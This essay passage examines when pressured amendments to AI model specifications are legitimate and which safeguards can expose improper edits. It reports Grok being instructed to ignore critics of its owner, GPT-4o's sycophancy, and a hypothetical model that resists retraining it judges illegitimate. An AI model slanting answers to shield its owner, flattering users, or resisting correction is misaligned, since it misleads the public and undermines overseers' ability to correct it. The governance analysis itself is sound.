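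An amendment that protects the person who demanded it from criticism is illegitimate even if it passes every other test, because it makes that person's other abuses of power harder to discover. The February 2025 instruction for Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump would have failed this test even if Congress had passed it into law. An amendment that corrects a specific falsehood about the person who demanded it does not fail this test if the developer would do the same for anyone.

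**The means** of pressure make an amendment illegitimate if the source made a threat it had no right to make and the threat changed the text, even if the threat was a bluff. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrong, and wrong in a different way, than a false warning about harm from some other source. An official who threatens an investigation without intending to open one still uses public power improperly.

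An amendment is illegitimate if it lacks **independent support**, meaning that the developer can offer no reason for the text except the penalty or reward. Offering another reason is not enough to make it legitimate, because a competent communications team can invent one for almost any sentence. Test results, complaints and drafts that predate the demand are much better evidence than an explanation written afterward.

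The other answers are matters of degree. **Standing** depends on the subject, so a child-safety regulator deserves more attention on self-harm than on tax policy. How much **normal process** matters depends on what the developer skipped and why. For example, OpenAI's late-night edit against GPT-4o's sycophancy was an urgent fix that brought the model closer to the existing Model Spec.

Following the process also means less when there is little process to follow. Carlsmith described decisions about Claude's constitution as "pretty informal", with an organization chart and people who make the final call. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends recognized places for writing and revising rules, stable change logs, published reasons, and an impartial review that can correct both individual outcomes and the rules themselves. If a developer had all of these, outsiders could check whether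 it had followed its process.

Disclosure lets people object to a bad amendment but doesn't make it acceptable. Carlsmith imagined Anthropic replacing Claude's constitution with an instruction to do whatever Dario Amodei says. If the company had to publish the change promptly, the public could protest, but Carlsmith conceded that protest might achieve nothing. Making amendments easy to reverse limits the damage from a mistake, but it also makes improper edits more tempting, because an owner who can change a prompt in minutes can change it back before anyone notices.

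A person judging an amendment can also ask whether they would accept the same means from their opponents. A supporter of Trump's order against "woke AI" could imagine a later president refusing to buy any model that doesn't treat systemic racism as an established fact. Someone who welcomed the letters from attorneys general about teenagers could imagine a similar letter calling information about gender identity harmful to minors. If they would accept a statute on that subject but not a threatening letter, they should have the same reservation about the letters they welcomed.

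The question reveals inconsistency only in people who approve or disapprove of a means of pressure depending on the politics of whoever is using it. People can still judge some demands to be better than others. For example, a person can consistently want the law to ban sexual images of children and to leave political opinions alone, whichever party is in power.

### Whether later endorsement can cure taint

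Suppose a developer adopts an amendment under an improper threat, and its board approves the text a month later. If the threat is still in force, the approval does not make the amendment legitimate, because coerced consent is invalid. But contract law usually allows people who signed under duress to affirm the agreement once the duress has ended, and a similar principle makes sense for specifications.

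Later endorsement can make an amendment adopted under pressure legitimate only if the people endorsing it know how it came about and can reject it without suffering the threatened penalty. They must also compare it with the old text on the evidence. Otherwise the amendment has an unfair advantage because it is already in place, and people may endorse it only to avoid the trouble of changing it back.

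An amendment may survive only because the pressure behind it has lasted, so its survival does not show that people endorse it. Users' satisfaction is also weak evidence if they never saw how the model behaved before the amendment. The model's approval is weaker still, because training it on the amended text may also train it to defend that text.

When a developer has adopted a rule under threat, it is better to keep the rule if it passes an honest review, and to publish the threat along with the result. Deleting a good rule would punish users for an official's misconduct. One objection is that keeping it rewards the person who made the threat, and that officials have more reason to threaten if they learn that developers will eventually ratify whatever they extract. Endorsing the rule after the review makes it legitimate from that date, but doesn't excuse the threat or justify the answers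 the model gave in the meantime.

Amendments that shield their source from scrutiny are the hardest to make legitimate afterwards, because they hide information people need when deciding whether to endorse them. If a chatbot has left out criticism of its owner for a year, its users can't easily judge whether it treats the owner fairly. The developer would have to remove the amendment and let people see the uncensored answers before asking whether they wanted it back.

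## Safeguards against improper pressure and how they have performed

To judge how an amendment came about, people need records of what changed, who asked for it and how the developer responded. Developers publish some of these records and have promised not to do certain things. Most existing safeguards can only expose improper pressure after it has happened.

### Dated versions and changelogs

OpenAI dates each version of the Model Spec, stores the text in a public code repository and summarizes most updates in its release notes. In a March 2026 account of this process, OpenAI argued that published rules constrain change because the company has to make any change explicit. This guards against demands that end up in the text, since an official who wants a favorable sentence risks journalists finding it. OpenAI also placed the Spec in the public domain, so anyone may keep and republish old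 versions.

By comparing versions of the Spec, Mowshowitz found the demotion of the rule on side effects and a subtler change in the October 2026 text. OpenAI's explanation of what root rules are for now put less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying applicable laws. He thought this was a mistake. The change could also make the Spec more responsive to governments that write their demands into law, although the 2025 text already mentioned violations of law.

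Some outsiders track such changes. ConductAtlas logs edits to OpenAI's safety page sentence by sentence, and rated one update that added three sentences and modified four as low severity. Counting sentences is useful for flagging edits, but it can't show how much they matter.

The public record also has gaps. OpenAI's archive starts with the second release, the February 12, 2025 revision on controversial topics, so anyone who wants to compare it with the May 2024 original has to find the original elsewhere.

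The summaries are less reliable than the archive. OpenAI listed four Model Spec updates in its release notes between September 2025 and August 2026, and described each partly with a catch-all phrase such as "a few other small changes". Such a phrase can hide an important amendment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) from April 11 had no red-line principles, the public commitments that appear near the start of the October version. OpenAI probably added them on September 12, when it mentioned only "expanded context" on its goals in the release notes. This change was good, but a summary that vague could just as easily hide a bad one.

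### Published system prompts

Publishing system prompts is a safeguard against pressure to change a model's behavior quickly, such as an owner's demand for an overnight edit. Users could object to Grok's July 2025 instruction about media bias because xAI had published it. Anthropic also publishes dated system prompts for its Claude apps.

However, readers can see only what the developer chooses to publish. xAI broke its promise of openness within two months, when unpublished instructions reached the live bot. A prompt also doesn't reveal what a model learned in training. The table shows which safeguards could reveal a change, depending on where the developer made it.

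| Where the developer made the change | Dated versions of the specification | Published system prompts | Repeated outside tests | Audit with internal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published specification | Yes | No | Only if behavior changes | Yes |
| System prompt | No | If the published copy is complete and current | Often, but not the cause | Yes |
| Training | No | No | Often, but not the cause | Yes |
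| Unpublished code or filters | No | No | Often, but not the cause | Yes |
| A version only for government users | No | No | Only if testers have access | If the audit includes it |

Developers could make published prompts more trustworthy with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the prompt's full text. The developer would attach the code to each answer and publish the prompt a month later. Anyone could then recompute the code, and the codes would not match if the developer had changed even one word. This would let a company keep a new prompt confidential for a while but prevent it from secretly changing the text before publication. A dishonest company could still attach the fingerprint of a harmless prompt while using another, so an auditor would have to inspect the software.

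### OpenAI's red-line commitment

OpenAI promises not to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own consumer products. It bases this promise on two red-line principles in the October 2025 Model Spec. The first is that people should be able to see the important rules and reasons behind its models' behavior, and OpenAI promises further transparency when it significantly adapts that behavior through system messages or because of local laws. The second is that customization, personalization and localization should never override any principle above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

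Objectivity is a user-level default, so the second principle protects it. If an official, an advertiser or a shareholder asked OpenAI to add a political slant to ChatGPT's system message, the company would have to refuse or break a public promise.

The exception makes the commitment stronger against informal demands than against laws. If a minister phoned OpenAI and asked it to have ChatGPT describe a disputed province as national territory, OpenAI couldn't cite legal compliance as a reason to agree. OpenAI could comply if the country's parliament passed a law requiring that description, though it would owe users an explanation. This distinction is reasonable in a democracy, but an authoritarian government can pass such a law whenever it likes.

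The commitment has other gaps:

- **Customers.** OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models, and administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow these principles but does not require it. A slanted prompt for a federal agency's staff could therefore fall outside the promise.
- **Weaker rules.** "No topic is off limits" is only a guideline, so the ban on overriding higher-level principles does not protect it. A separate section does forbid the model from steering users by concealing facts or refusing to discuss controversial topics.
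- **Other methods.** OpenAI could change ChatGPT's political answers through training, or amend the Spec's definition of objectivity, without using a system message.

No breach is publicly known, but outsiders can't read ChatGPT's system messages, so they can't confirm that OpenAI has kept its promise. Publishing those messages would make the promise much more valuable.

### Public input as a counterweight

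A developer that knows what the public wants can cite that when a powerful person demands the opposite. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes the company's largest published attempt to find out. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own languages.

Without reading the Model Spec, each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers using the Spec and compared the two sets of rankings.

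People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, while the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. So the study gives OpenAI good evidence that people want an objective default, but less support for its rules on which political material a model should write, and politicians are especially likely to want those rules changed.

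The 80% figure does not measure approval of the Spec. GPT-5 had to interpret vague rules, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced its interpretations. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than the Spec's text. The figure's significance also depends on how OpenAI scored agreement. If it counted agreement over pairs of answers, random guessing would have scored 50%.

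To turn disagreements into proposed amendments, OpenAI had a researcher draft some and a reasoning model draft others. Staff then reviewed them alongside safety policy and product plans. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the proposals fared as follows:

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Clarify that the model may write political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic | Adopted |
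| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred for more research and product work |

OpenAI included changes based on public input in the version of September 12, sixteen days after publishing the study. Its refusal to allow more tailored political content is defensible, because participants judged single answers and OpenAI had not asked them to consider a campaign generating millions. But OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and never showed participants the final proposals. It said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules at higher levels of authority, so the public had the least influence over rules that nobody can override.

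These limits make public input a weak safeguard. But OpenAI published the participants' responses, so if it later changes its political rules in a way participants opposed, critics can ask why.

### What Anthropic's constitution says about revision and illegitimate control

Anthropic says in its January 2026 constitution that it expects to revise the document and that parts of it may look badly mistaken in retrospect. The company promises to explain its reasoning to Claude, seek feedback from Claude models and develop ways for Claude to express disagreement. The constitution takes precedence over Anthropic's more specific guidelines, so staff shouldn't be able to reverse one of its principles in a less visible document. But it sets no notice period for amendments and does not require anyone outside the company to approve them.

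Anthropic also tries to make Claude itself a safeguard. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, the power remains accountable and the people involved are acting openly. If Claude has strong evidence that someone is training it without authorization, or that Anthropic is engaging in extreme misconduct through its official processes, it should stop helping.

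Claude still should not deceive Anthropic, sabotage its work or resist retraining. Anthropic has a good reason for this limit, since a model that fought every amendment it considered illegitimate could also fight the correction of a dangerous flaw. But the limit also means that Anthropic, if pressured, could train a new version of Claude on an improper amendment. These provisions are mainly for extreme cases, and would not cover a slightly slanted sentence about immigration that Anthropic approved through its official process. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so it may not fully apply to a specialized model for a government customer.

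OpenAI faces a similar trade-off. The October 2025 Spec directs the model to follow the version it was trained on and ignore earlier, later or alternative ones. This stops someone from overriding the rules by pasting a fake amendment into a conversation, but it also leaves the model no basis for preferring an older rule to an improper replacement. Mowshowitz reports that under the October 2026 version, the model should flag compromised oversight while still supporting correction and shutdown.

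### Outside audits

Auditors with access to a developer's internal records could examine drafts, reviewers' comments, the history of live prompts and changes to training data, which outsiders can't see. They could check whether an amendment went through the usual process and whether staff had proposed it before a demand arrived. An audit that only tests the model would miss an improper amendment that had not yet changed the model's answers.

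The impartial review that *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends would need similar access. The outside reviews of Claude's political conversations are a useful start, but they don't show who asked for a rule.

An auditor that depends on the developer for its fees may be reluctant to embarrass it. A government auditor would be more independent of the company but could itself become a source of pressure, particularly if it decided which political answers were acceptable. One solution would be for several developers to pay into a common fund, and for a body that neither they nor the government controlled to choose the auditor. The auditor should check only whether the developer followed its process and told the truth about it, so that the auditor does not end up helping to write the specification.

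### Logs of government requests

Internet platforms offer a precedent for exposing government pressure. Google began publishing counts of government requests for user data and content removal in 2010, and OpenAI and Anthropic now report government requests for user data. The two AI companies could extend those reports to requests to change how a model behaves.

A useful log entry would give the date, the official or agency, the requested change, any legal basis, any consequence the official mentioned, and the developer's response. The log should include phone calls and meetings, because an official who wants to avoid a legal challenge has reason not to put a threat in writing. The developer would not have to decide whether a request caused a later amendment, which would avoid much of the difficulty that software companies raised about telling US agencies which changes they had made for other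 governments. Unlike the companies' disclosures to those agencies, the log would be public and would include the federal government's own requests.

Developers may hesitate to publish a demand from an official who can punish them. A legal duty to keep the log would help, because the company could tell the official that it had no choice. Secrecy orders are harder to handle. Some internet companies have used a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret orders, which they stop publishing if one arrives. Reddit included such a statement in its transparency report for 2014 and omitted it the following year. A developer could state every quarter that no government has secretly asked it to change its specification.

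A request log cannot record changes that a developer makes in anticipation of a request. It also misses orders from the developer's owners unless the developer logs those too. The simplest way to do so would be to record every amendment that skipped the ordinary review, along with who ordered it and why.

### Protection for whistleblowers

If a company hides a demand or leaves it out of the log, an employee may be the only person who can reveal it. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec forbids its models from acting as whistleblowers, so the employee can't count on the model to reveal it.

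Whistleblower protections are poorly suited to employees who report political edits to an AI's behavior. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, protects certain employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An order to make a chatbot kinder to a politician would fall far below that threshold. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, covered violations of federal law and substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. These categories are broader, but a political edit ordered by a company's owner may fit none of them.

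A better rule would protect employees who report that their company secretly departed from its published process or misled the public about its specification. They would not have to prove that the amendment was harmful or politically motivated. Because the federal government might be the source of the pressure, they would also need somewhere else to report, such as state officials, an independent auditor or journalists. The protection shouldn't cover every disagreement over wording, because staff who lost an ordinary argument could then publish confidential drafts in revenge.

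### The objection that companies can amend their own safeguards

Most of these safeguards are voluntary, and a company can amend them just as it can amend its political rules. Newsroom America's report on the October 2026 update says that, according to OpenAI, the company writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. A government that could force OpenAI to change the rules might also be able to make it delete its red lines first.

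A promise can be useful even if the company can withdraw it. Without the red-line commitment, OpenAI could quietly add a political instruction to ChatGPT's system message and claim that it had never ruled this out. With the commitment, it has to refuse, break its word and risk a leak, or withdraw the promise publicly. A public withdrawal would warn people that something was wrong, much as the removal of a warrant canary does. The commitment therefore makes the company less useful to an official who wants secrecy.

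People can respond to a developer withdrawing a safeguard only if they notice in time. The developer could announce any weakening of its safeguards 60 days in advance and keep the old rule in force until the change takes effect. It would need an exception for emergencies, but emergency amendments could expire automatically unless reviewers approved them. The developer could also write these commitments into contracts with large customers, who could then sue if it broke them.

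Consumer protection law lets the Federal Trade Commission act against companies that deceive the public, which could include a developer that secretly broke a promise about its model. But a commission led by the president's appointees is unlikely to punish a company for doing what the president wanted. State attorneys general have similar powers and may belong to the other party, which makes them a better check on federal pressure. Some, however, could use a lawsuit to press for their own changes.

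These safeguards would do little to restrain an owner who doesn't mind being seen to interfere. Musk publicly announced that he would fix Grok's answers, so publicity alone was not going to stop him. Users can leave and customers can refuse to renew their contracts, but only if they have a better alternative.
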